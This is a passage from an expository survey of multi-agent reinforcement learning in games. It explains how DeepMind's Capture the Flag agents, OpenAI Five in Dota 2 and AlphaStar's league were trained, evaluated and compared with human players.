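An evenly matched agent has a relative chance of 1. An agent that the first would beat two times in three has a relative chance of 0.61, and one that it would beat five times in six has 0.14. The four players then form two teams at random. Close matches are more useful for learning because the result depends more on how well each side played.

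DeepMind ran 1,920 matches in parallel. Each agent played about 450,000 in all, or more than four years of continuous play.

### A network with two speeds

A player has to react to an opponent within a fraction of a second but also remember a route from two minutes ago. The FTW network therefore has two recurrent parts, which carry information forward from earlier steps. The fast part updates at every step, and the slow part updates once every τ steps, where τ is between 5 and 20 (roughly a third of a second to 1.3 seconds). Population-based training adjusts τ as well.

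At each step the agent draws a random vector, z, and bases its action on it. The slow part predicts a distribution P for z over the next τ steps, without seeing the images that arrive in the meantime. The fast part uses the latest image to compute its own distribution, Q. Training maximises

E_Q[R] − D_KL(Q ‖ P),

where R is the discounted reward to come. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P and is zero when they are identical. The fast part can still respond to a surprise, such as an opponent coming around a corner, but the departure costs something and is worthwhile only if it brings enough extra reward. This favours consistent sequences of actions. It also pushes the slow part to retain whatever helps to predict them. Both parts share an external memory, in which the agent can store information and look it up later.

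### What each component contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues compared FTW with simpler versions. One test was fetch, Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of an agent played together on unfamiliar indoor maps, and none of the agents in the table had trained on fetch.

| Agent | What it adds to the one above | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with the game's standard points | – | 9 |
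| Population with the game's standard points | 30 agents and evolved hyperparameters | 14 |
| FTW with a one-speed network | evolved rewards | 23 |
| FTW | two-speed network with external memory | 37 |

The game's scripted bots collected 14. Since fetch involves no tagging, these differences must come from navigation and from how well the teammates share the work, though the test cannot separate these two factors. An FTW agent trained only on fetch reached 44, not far above the ordinary agent.

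Jaderberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that the FTW agents outperformed the average human player in the full game after about 100,000 training games and strong players after about 180,000.

### The human tournament

The human ratings came from 40 people with experience of first-person games. After two practice games against bots, each person played seven matches on new indoor maps with randomly chosen teammates and opponents. These could be people, FTW agents or agents with the one-speed network. The players did not know which were which and could not talk to each other.

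Pairs of FTW agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The Verge, as quoted by Slashdot, reported win probabilities of 74 per cent for teams of agents, 52 per cent for strong human players and 43 per cent for average ones. These must be averages over many combinations of teammates and opponents, because strong players won far fewer than half their games against pairs of agents.

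People beat a pair of FTW agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then the win probability was 5 per cent. An equally good pair of agents would win half the time, so replacing one agent with a person removed nearly all of a team's chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues interpret the mixed teams' occasional wins as evidence that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. This evidence is weak, because a mixed team would also do better than two humans if the agent simply played well by itself. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, who had been forbidden to communicate.

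"Human-level" here means the level of these 40 people. The strong players were the top eight, ranked by their results in the same tournament. Jaderberg and colleagues report no matches against professional Quake III players.

### Two testers look for a weakness

Two professional games testers then tried to beat a fixed pair of FTW agents. They could talk freely and play as many games as they liked. After six hours on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training, the testers were winning consistently. They studied which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. This approach did not work when the map changed for every match. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won only 25 per cent of these games and drew 6.3 per cent.

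The 25 per cent figure became the better-known result. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that the testers' success on the fixed map appeared only in a supplement to the *Science* paper. Both results matter for judging the agents. The agents had stopped learning, so they kept using the same routes however often they lost, much as Skynet kept losing to the same tricks in StarCraft. Random maps prevent agents from memorising a layout, but they also keep opponents from memorising the agents' habits.

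### Reaction times and aim

The human players had a sharper picture and finer controls than the agents, and they received 60 images a second instead of 15. The agents had the advantage in tagging.

| Measure | FTW agents | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
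| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |

To test how much accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues made some of the agents' tags fail at random. As accuracy fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the agents' win rate against scripted bots of medium difficulty fell from 100 to 90 per cent. With human-level accuracy, they still won more often than people did against the same bots, but their average margin in flags was about the same. Better aim may therefore explain much of why the agents beat the bots by so many flags.

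They used the same technique to lengthen the time to a successful tag. Averages of up to 375 ms did not affect the win rate, but at 448 ms it fell to 85 per cent. Discarding more tags could not slow the agents any further, so the test never reached the human average of 627 ms. Both experiments also used bots as opponents, and an agent that wins every game against a weak opponent can lose much of its advantage before its win rate falls. On the other hand, the agents might have adapted to these handicaps if they had been retrained with them.

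The 2019 *Science* version by Jaderberg and colleagues included a better experiment, in which new agents trained while seeing everything 267 ms late. If that delay adds to the original 258 ms, the total is 525 ms, close to the human figure of 559 ms. Intermediate players won 12 per cent of their games against the delayed agents, strong players 21 per cent and the two testers 30 per cent. These agents made about as many tags as people did, but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. Fast reactions therefore cannot explain most of the agents' success.

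### How the teamwork developed

Jaderberg and colleagues looked for tactics without defining them beforehand. They cut matches into two-second clips and described each moment with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent could see its teammate or whether an opponent held a flag. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a clustering method sorted the results into 32 groups. The researchers recognised many of the groups as familiar tactics.

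Only agents with the two-speed network learned to camp in the enemy base, and they did so early in training. When a team captures a flag, the flag reappears at its owners' base, where a waiting player can take it immediately. Following a teammate who was carrying the flag became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The 2019 account suggests that the agents had by then learned to complement each other instead. Some later methods assign teammates different roles, but nobody had done so for these agents.

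Defence of the home base became more common again towards the end of training. Over the whole of training, the evolved reward for picking up the enemy flag shrank from a large initial value, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. The larger penalty may explain the increased defence, but the two changes are only known to have coincided.

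The agents' mix of behaviours was most like the human players' after about 200,000 games, around the time the agents' rating passed that of the strong players. After that, their play became less human-like as they continued to improve.

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech argued in The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) that the agents were not really collaborating, because they only responded to the game and exchanged no messages. He also considered strategy and coordination in Quake simple. Jaderberg declined to define teamwork, but said that an agent's camping in the enemy base "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates".

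Riedl's definition seems too strict, because players can cooperate silently if each can predict what the other will do. Waiting in the enemy base makes little sense unless a teammate is bringing the flag home. But an agent may wait there simply because it has learned that doing so usually leads to a reward, and ignore what its current teammate is doing. Watching the agents play cannot show which explanation is right, but it would help to know whether an agent keeps track of its teammate at all.

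### What the network keeps track of

Jaderberg and colleagues investigated this with 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", in versions about the past, present and near future, 200 in total. For each question they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the answer from the agent's internal state. The agent was never trained on these questions. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random yes case above a random no case, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On the question of whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the probe scored 91 per cent for FTW and 70 per cent for the self-play agent.

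Information about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by the enemy base and picking up the flag, and later by tagging and the teammate's situation. After 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate was holding the flag was spread across many neurons. By about 200,000 games, it could be read from a single neuron that was active only when the teammate had the flag. The agent also came to use its external memory more selectively. Once it had found the entrances to the two bases on an indoor map, it mostly recalled memories from those places.

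So the agents did keep track of their teammates, but a probe can find information that an agent never uses. Jaderberg and colleagues came closer to testing use when they measured which pixels most affected the agent's estimate of its future reward. These included pixels showing flags, other players and on-screen status information. They did not run the more direct test of altering the teammate neuron to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

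### Later agents

By the time of the *Science* paper, DeepMind had extended the method to the full game of Quake III Arena, with professionally played maps, more items and other team modes. In their 2019 account, Jaderberg and colleagues give no win rates for these agents, saying only that they were "starting to challenge the skills of our human researchers". They also credit population-based training among many agents as a foundation of AlphaStar, whose league develops the idea further.

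In *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020) kept FTW's training method but replaced its recurrent network. Their agent has a slow part and three fast ones. The first fast part chooses the actions, using both the current images and long-term memory. The second uses only recent observations. The third receives no images and uses long-term memory and the agent's latest actions and rewards. During training, a penalty for disagreement pushes all three towards the same policy, so that both recent observations and long-term memory have to contain what the agent needs to act.

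An agent with an ordinary one-speed network won 50 per cent of games against level 4 bots, the second-highest level. A two-speed version without the penalty won 62 per cent, and the full agent won nearly 90 per cent, so most of the gain came from training the parts to agree. Stooke and colleagues did not test their agent against people.

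## Dota 2: OpenAI Five and one network playing five heroes

OpenAI trained a single network to play all five heroes on a Dota 2 team, whereas each Capture the Flag agent had its own network. The company's first Dota 2 program played a simplified one-against-one version of the game and beat the professional player Danil "Dendi" Ishutin in 2017. OpenAI then trained the five-hero system, OpenAI Five, from June 2018 to April 2019 through self-play, without imitating human games.

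### Five copies of one network

The final network has about 159 million parameters, 84 per cent of them in a type of recurrent layer called a long short-term memory (LSTM). In a match, five copies of the network run side by side, one for each hero, with identical parameters but separate memories. Because of this parameter sharing, all five heroes' experience trains the same network, so what it learns with one hero can help it play the others.

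At each step, each copy of the network receives about 16,000 values. Most describe up to 189 units, such as heroes, creeps and buildings, including their position, attack damage and recent health. If an enemy hero has disappeared into the fog, the copy receives the values from when that hero was last visible. The network compresses these values into one vector, adds a second vector that identifies the hero it controls, and passes both to the LSTM. It then uses the LSTM's output to calculate probabilities for the hero's next action and estimate future reward.

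The five copies receive almost the same inputs, so they act differently mainly because each is told which hero it controls. In June 2018 OpenAI reported that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. The final design described by Berner and colleagues comes closer to having one. Before the LSTM, for a quarter of the processed inputs, each copy receives the largest of the five copies' values. The few inputs that differ between heroes include each hero's previous action, so in principle this step could pass information about that action to its teammates. Berner and colleagues did not test whether this made a difference.

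### Proximal policy optimisation

OpenAI Five learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent first plays for a while with its current policy, π_old. Training then compares what happened with what the network expected. If V(hₜ) is the network's estimate of future reward after history hₜ, the surprise at step t is

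δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ).

Suppose the network expected 4, then received a reward of 1 and now expects 3.5. With γ close to 1, the surprise is +0.5. An action may also have effects that appear later, so its advantage, A, adds up the surprises that follow, with decreasing weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ = 0.95 for OpenAI Five.

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The difficulty is deciding how far to change the policy, because the advantages describe games played by the old one. If x = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h) is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

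min( xA, clip(x, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

OpenAI Five uses ε = 0.2, so the clip function raises any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2.

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +2. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective from 2 to 2.4, but raising it to 0.15 leaves the objective at 2.4, so the gradient stops pushing the probability up. If the advantage was −2, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.08. But if an update has raised this bad action's probability to 0.15, the minimum selects the unclipped value, −3, and clipping does not weaken the gradient that pushes the probability back down.

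Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. Berner and colleagues also considered other methods for Dota 2, and PPO was the first to show progress. Researchers later applied PPO to small StarCraft teams, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same clipped objective.

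### Past opponents and fresh data

The network played 80 per cent of its training games against its current self. It played the other 20 per cent against past versions so that it would still be able to beat older strategies. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and its chance of selection was proportional to e^qᵢ. The score fell when the current network beat that version and stayed the same when the current network lost, so versions that could still win came up more often.

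The games ran on 80,000 to 172,800 processor cores, and each update used between one and three million time steps. At first, the machines sent data for training only after a match ended. By then some of it was hours old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data every 34 seconds of play.

In small-scale experiments, training slowed considerably when the data came from a network only about eight versions old, which meant a delay of a few minutes. In these experiments, using each piece of data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and using it about six times stopped one run from progressing beyond a very low level. Schulman and colleagues had designed PPO to make several passes over the same data, but in Dota 2 it worked best when each piece was used about once.

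The network also had to learn from rewards that came long after the actions that led to them. Training adjusted the LSTM on stretches of only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so anything further away could affect learning only through the value estimates. Berner and colleagues gradually raised the discount factor, γ, to 1 − 1/6300, at which a win 20,000 steps away counts for about 4 per cent of its value, compared with two billionths at γ = 0.999. They defined an agent's horizon, the timescale over which future rewards are discounted, as the length of a step divided by 1 − γ. An agent trained with a three-minute horizon improved when they continued its training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes.

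### Team spirit

The OpenAI team chose the rewards at the start of the project, based on its knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | the hero who gains it |
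| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |

Heroes become much more powerful during a match, so late events would otherwise dominate training. To prevent this, all rewards except the one for winning shrink by 40 per cent every ten minutes. The reward function also subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, which makes the game zero-sum. Otherwise, both teams could do well by collecting gold and leaving each other alone.

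Rewarding each hero for its own achievements makes credit assignment easier, but it can also make heroes selfish. Berner and colleagues controlled this with a parameter they called team spirit, τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn 0, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The total is still 1. The same arithmetic gives the amount a teammate must earn for a hero to benefit from giving up a reward of 1.

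| Team spirit | Hero who earned 1 receives | Each teammate receives | Teammate's gain that would justify giving up 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none is large enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | more than 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | more than 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | more than 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | more than 1 |

Only τ = 1 rewards each hero purely for the team's total, which is what matters for winning. But four-fifths of the weight in a hero's reward then falls on what its teammates did, which is mostly noise early in training. In small experiments, τ = 0 worked best at the very beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 reached a moderate level of skill fastest. OpenAI Five's training therefore started with τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1.

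Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later in training but did not test this. They afterwards trained a second network, called Rerun, which became stronger than OpenAI Five even though its τ never went above 0.8.

They also trained an agent rewarded only for the final result, with a horizon of an hour. It learned much more slowly but comfortably surpassed a scripted bot, whereas the Capture the Flag agent trained this way had not improved at all. The Dota 2 agent played the early game poorly but learned to coordinate fights later in the match. The heroes could therefore learn to cooperate without shaped rewards, at least at this modest level.

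### Surgery

During the ten months of training, OpenAI kept adding inputs, actions and items, while Valve kept changing the game. Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so OpenAI transferred the old network's parameters to a new one, a process it called surgery. It did this successfully more than twenty times.

The aim was for the new network to play exactly as the old one had and then improve. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx and the team wants to add new inputs x′. It extends the weight matrix with zeros, so that

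y = [W 0] [x; x′] = Wx,

and the new inputs have no effect until training finds a use for them. To add units inside the network, the team gave them random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. Neither approach worked for doubling the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, because its outputs feed back into it. The team used small random weights instead, as large as they could be without visibly harming play.

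Changes to the game itself needed a different approach. When the network first took control of buyback, which lets a dead hero pay to return at once, it used buyback worse than the old script had and began adapting its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks. The team solved this by introducing the new action in a few training games and slowly increasing the share to 100 per cent.

In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated the choice of which parameters to keep. In a test that added 12 inputs per hero, their method transferred 98.68 per cent of the parameters. They estimated that retraining for two months after each of 20 major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. If each change had required retraining, the team would probably have made fewer changes.

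### Matches against professionals

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | five strong players, four of them former or current professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | a team of Chinese stars | 0–1 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
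| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

The two losses on 22 and 23 August were at The International, the game's main annual tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that its team had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Until less than a week before the first match, OpenAI had trained the system with a private, invulnerable courier for each hero, which brought healing items and let the heroes attack almost constantly. It then switched to the normal rule of one vulnerable courier per team. OpenAI did not blame the losses on this change and thought the system needed more training and fewer bugs. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, both human teams also trapped OpenAI's heroes in situations they had not learned to escape.

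Eight months later, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. It was the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport.

Part of OpenAI Five's advantage may have come from the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes. It had trained with random line-ups, but its network estimated its chance of winning. OpenAI computed this estimate for the opening moments of all 4.9 million possible match-ups and used a search to pick the hero with the best worst-case outcome. In the first game against OG, the estimate rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent after OG's first choice, and OG's next two choices raised it further. These estimates are for games in which both sides play like OpenAI Five, so they may not apply to human opponents.

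An earlier game suggests that the draft can strongly affect the result. For the third game on 5 August, OpenAI (2018) let the audience choose the system's heroes, and the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up. The network's estimated chance of winning was 2.9 per cent before the game, and it lost.

### The public arena

OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019, because two games were too few to show whether the system had weaknesses. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some as early as the draft. Excluding those games lowers its win rate only slightly, to 99.0 per cent (4,075 wins and 42 losses).

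*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) notes that twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once, and that one of them won ten games in a row. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off learning during the event, so teams could repeat whatever had worked. The Capture the Flag testers had found a similar weakness when they played repeatedly on one map. A win rate averaged over thousands of teams shows that few people can beat a system, but it doesn't measure how reliably the best of them could do so with practice.

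### Was scale the missing ingredient?

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five without the new ideas it had expected to need, especially hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy sets goals for a low-level one. OpenAI (2019) concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale" and attributed the difference between losing at The International and beating OG to eight times more training compute.

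By the OG match, updating the network had used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. These updates accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost of training. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing actions in them. In total, OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

Rerun complicates this explanation. Berner and colleagues trained it from scratch over two months in 2019, using the final version of the network, inputs and game. It used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute and won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI's figures imply that the version that lost at The International had used about 100 petaflop/s-days, so Rerun became far stronger with about 1.5 times as much compute. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from better design, although the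 team discovered that design during the long first run. Rerun's success also shows that surgery limited OpenAI Five's skill, which had levelled off below what a fresh network could reach.

Using more hardware also had diminishing returns. In early training, a batch eight times larger made learning only about 2.5 times faster. Berner and colleagues suspected that the benefit would increase later in training but did not test this.

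In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) raises the broader objection that developers can reach any level of skill with unlimited training data, so skill at one game reveals little about a system's ability to learn new things. This does not contradict OpenAI's finding, which was about what it takes to play Dota 2 well. OpenAI named reducing the experience needed as a next challenge. Its result still shows that a long game with hidden information does not necessarily require a hierarchy designed by people.

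### How close it was to ordinary Dota 2

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17. In a Reddit discussion hosted by OpenAI team member nadipity, one player calculated that these heroes form 6,188 different teams of five, or 0.0037 per cent of the teams possible with all 117. That percentage overstates the limit, because a network that has learned to play each hero doesn't need to have seen every combination. But each new hero brings abilities that the network must learn to use or counter when playing the others.

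Berner and colleagues reply that, in one experiment, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20 per cent slower than with 17. But when OpenAI trained with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, OpenAI Five's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players and was not improving fast enough to be ready for the match against OG. Later work on Honor of Kings used larger hero pools.

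Scripts also handled some decisions, such as which items to buy. Berner and colleagues believed the network could eventually have made these decisions better, but saw no need to replace the scripts once the network was beating the best players. An OpenAI engineer said in the Reddit discussion that the network had learned to manage its inventory about as well as the script. The team removed this skill before the OG match because training had become unstable.

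The criticism that attracted the most attention was that the system received more information at once than a human player. A person looks at one part of the map at a time and has to click on a unit to check its details, while all five copies received everything visible to the team at every step. Canaan and colleagues quote an article in Motherboard that called such advantages "basically cheating". In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), OpenAI's Greg Brockman replied that people can scroll around the map and have a minimap that summarises it. Berner and colleagues add that they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. They did not believe the difference significantly biased the comparison, but they did not measure its effect.

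Reaction time raises a similar problem. The June 2018 version reacted in 80 milliseconds on average. The final version took 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in laboratory tests. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that people probably react more slowly in a real match, where they do not know what to watch for. Canaan and colleagues summarise comments by the AI researcher Mike Cook, who had noticed the heroes interrupting spells and combining abilities with timing that seemed impossible for people. He warned that such skill in fights could make the system look better at the rest of the game than it was. OpenAI did not train a slower version to check this, although DeepMind had done so for Capture the Flag.

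These advantages matter especially for teamwork. Human players have to talk to agree on a target, and each may be looking at something different. Five copies of one network process almost the same information in the same way, so their coordinated attacks are weak evidence that they could work with other teammates.

### People and agents on the same team

OpenAI tested this at the OG event by putting two people and three copies of the network on each team. The network had never trained with human teammates, and OpenAI was surprised at how well it played with them. Sheever, a Dota 2 presenter who played in the match, said "my Viper gave his life for me at some point" about a hero on her team, and took this as a sign that it trusted her. A simpler explanation is the reward, since with a team spirit of 1 a hero's own death lowers its reward no more than a teammate's death does.

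During the arena, 18,689 members of the public also played this way. The testers reported that they felt supported and enjoyed the games, but OpenAI published no figures on how well the mixed teams played. Because both teams at the OG event included copies of the network, the result could not show how much the people contributed or how well the copies adapted to them.

### What the network predicts about its own plans

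During the mixed games, the human players could see some of what their AI teammates were about to do. This information came from small networks, called decoders, trained to read the LSTM's internal state and predict future events, such as where a hero would go or which enemy building it would help destroy. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) describe the method in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*.

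The difficulty was that the training data came in 34-second pieces, and many of these events happen later than that. Raiman and colleagues gave each moment a target between 0 and 1. If xₜ is 1 when the event is about to happen and 0 otherwise, the target is

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900.

A tower that will fall in 60 seconds (450 steps) therefore gives a target of about 0.61. The decoder's own prediction at the end of each piece substitutes for the part of the game that follows.

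The decoders could often predict attacks on buildings 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the heroes were in position. In the second game, they stopped predicting an attack when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. Predictions about the team's own attacks stopped improving after about 10,000 versions of the network, while predictions about the enemy's attacks kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000.

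Berner and colleagues found that in some attacks, the decoders for all five heroes correctly predicted that their heroes would take part. In others, the decoders for one or two heroes predicted that they would not, and those heroes were busy elsewhere. The identical networks had divided the work even though nobody had assigned the heroes permanent roles. The heroes generally moved between areas of the map more often than human players do, and they learned to concentrate gold on the strongest heroes, as human teams do.

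At one stage, the heroes tended to stay together on one of the three main paths, or lanes, and fight whoever came, which gave up the resources on the other two. To spread them out, OpenAI randomly assigned heroes to lanes during training and penalised them for leaving. A later experiment found that this had made little difference.

Raiman and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of planning. The internal state does contain information about what will happen, but that could be because the current situation makes it predictable. If five healthy heroes are standing near a weak tower, an attack is likely whether or not the network has planned one. A decoder trained on the same observations without access to the LSTM would help distinguish these explanations, but Raiman and colleagues report no such comparison. They also did not alter the internal state to see whether the heroes would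 change course. An accurate forecast is still useful to a human teammate, even if it does not reflect a plan.

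## StarCraft II: AlphaStar and training against a league of opponents

OpenAI Five played most of its training games against its current self. DeepMind found that StarCraft II needed more varied opponents, because an army that easily beats one opponent can lose badly to another. So it trained its StarCraft II system, AlphaStar, in a league of agents, some of which existed only to find the others' weaknesses. AlphaStar's multi-agent learning comes from this training. In matches it never has to coordinate with a teammate, because it plays one-against-one and a single network commands its whole army.

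### How self-play goes in circles

Strength is transitive if A always beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. It is non-transitive if C can beat A. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an October post about the final system, illustrates this with three Protoss units. Immortals, which are heavy ground units, beat stalkers. Stalkers shoot down void rays, which fly. Void rays beat immortals, which cannot shoot at flying units. Suppose that each army wins 80 per cent of its games against the one it counters:

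| Win rate of | against immortals | against stalkers | against void rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortals | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Stalkers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Void rays | 80% | 20% | 50% |

An agent that plays immortals against itself learns to switch to void rays, then to stalkers, then back to immortals. After each switch, it beats its previous self 80 per cent of the time.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, make this precise. Let φ(v, w) be the probability that agent v beats agent w, minus one half. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

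φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

A game is cyclic if each agent's φ averages zero over all opponents, as in the table, where every row averages 50 per cent. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play makes progress on the transitive part, because a new agent that beats the previous version also beats the earlier ones, but it can run forever on the cyclic part without improving.

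One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its past versions with equal probability. In the example, no army wins more than half its games against an equal mix of the three, so training no longer pushes the agent to cycle through them. But an agent that has trained for weeks beats most of its past versions nearly every time, so it learns little from those games. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft II agents.

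### Imitating human players

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to predict human players' actions in 971,000 replays of games by players ranked in the top 22 per cent. They trained a separate network for each race. A second round of training, on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, raised the Protoss network's win rate against the "elite" built-in AI from 87 to 96 per cent.

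They also extracted a summary of each player's strategy, called z, which lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The network received z as an extra input in 90 per cent of cases and a blank in the rest, so it could follow a particular strategy, such as an early rush, or choose its own.

Before any reinforcement learning, these networks had an average rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, which placed them above 84 per cent of human players. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, had not expected imitation to work at all in such a long game. A small mistake takes an imitator into a situation that its examples do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. If the expected loss per step is ε, the total loss over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε, so doubling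 the length of a game can quadruple the total loss. That is a worst case, though, and nearly a million replays probably include many players recovering from mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning that stays close to human play

AlphaStar then learned from matches against other agents. Its reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. Unlike OpenAI Five, it got no reward for gold or destroyed buildings, so human play had to guide its exploration.

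Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. When it first builds flying units, it uses them badly and loses, so it returns to ground units before it learns to use flying units well. To prevent this, they penalised AlphaStar throughout training whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games they also gave it z, a summary of the strategy in a human replay, and rewarded it for following that strategy. One of these rewards depended on the edit distance between AlphaStar's build order and the human player's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

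The result of a match is a poor guide to any single action in it. An excellent opening can precede a blunder that loses the game, and ordinary training would then make the opening less likely. AlphaStar's upgoing policy update reduces this problem by changing the return that it uses to judge an action:

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action was at least as good as expected, and
Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise,

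where V is the network's estimate of the outcome. Credit flows back from the real result as long as play went well. At the first poor action, the estimate replaces what really followed, so the blunder does not count against the opening. Adding this update raised the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 73 to 82 per cent.

During training, the network that estimated V also received the opponent's observations, which made its estimates less noisy. Without these observations, the win rate in the same test was only 22 per cent. AlphaStar did not need V in real matches, so it did not have this information when it played people.

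### Three kinds of agent

The league contained twelve learning agents and a growing collection of players, which were frozen copies of those agents at earlier moments.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | Returns to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and old players it can no longer beat | never |
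| Main exploiter | 3 | current main agents, or their past versions while it is still weak | whenever it adds a copy to the league |
| League exploiter | 6 | all past players | with 25% probability when it adds a copy |

A main agent has to beat every opponent, while a main exploiter only has to beat the main agents, even if any other opponent could beat it easily. Once a main exploiter wins more than 70 per cent of its games against all three main agents, or reaches a time limit, it adds a copy of itself to the league. The main agents then train against that copy and have to learn a defence. League exploiters, which main exploiters do not target, look for strategies that beat the entire league. Resetting an exploiter to the imitation network helps it find a different weakness each time.

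Main agents choose past players by prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours difficult opponents. If x_B is an agent's probability of beating player B, it selects B with probability

f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C), where f(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ,

and the sum runs over all the candidates. A larger k concentrates games on the hardest ones. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. With k = 2 and three candidates, the two rules work out as follows.

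| Agent's win rate against the opponent | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

With three opponents, fictitious self-play would give each a third of the games. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players, with each agent using 32 of Google's machine-learning chips.

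### The matches against TLO and MaNa

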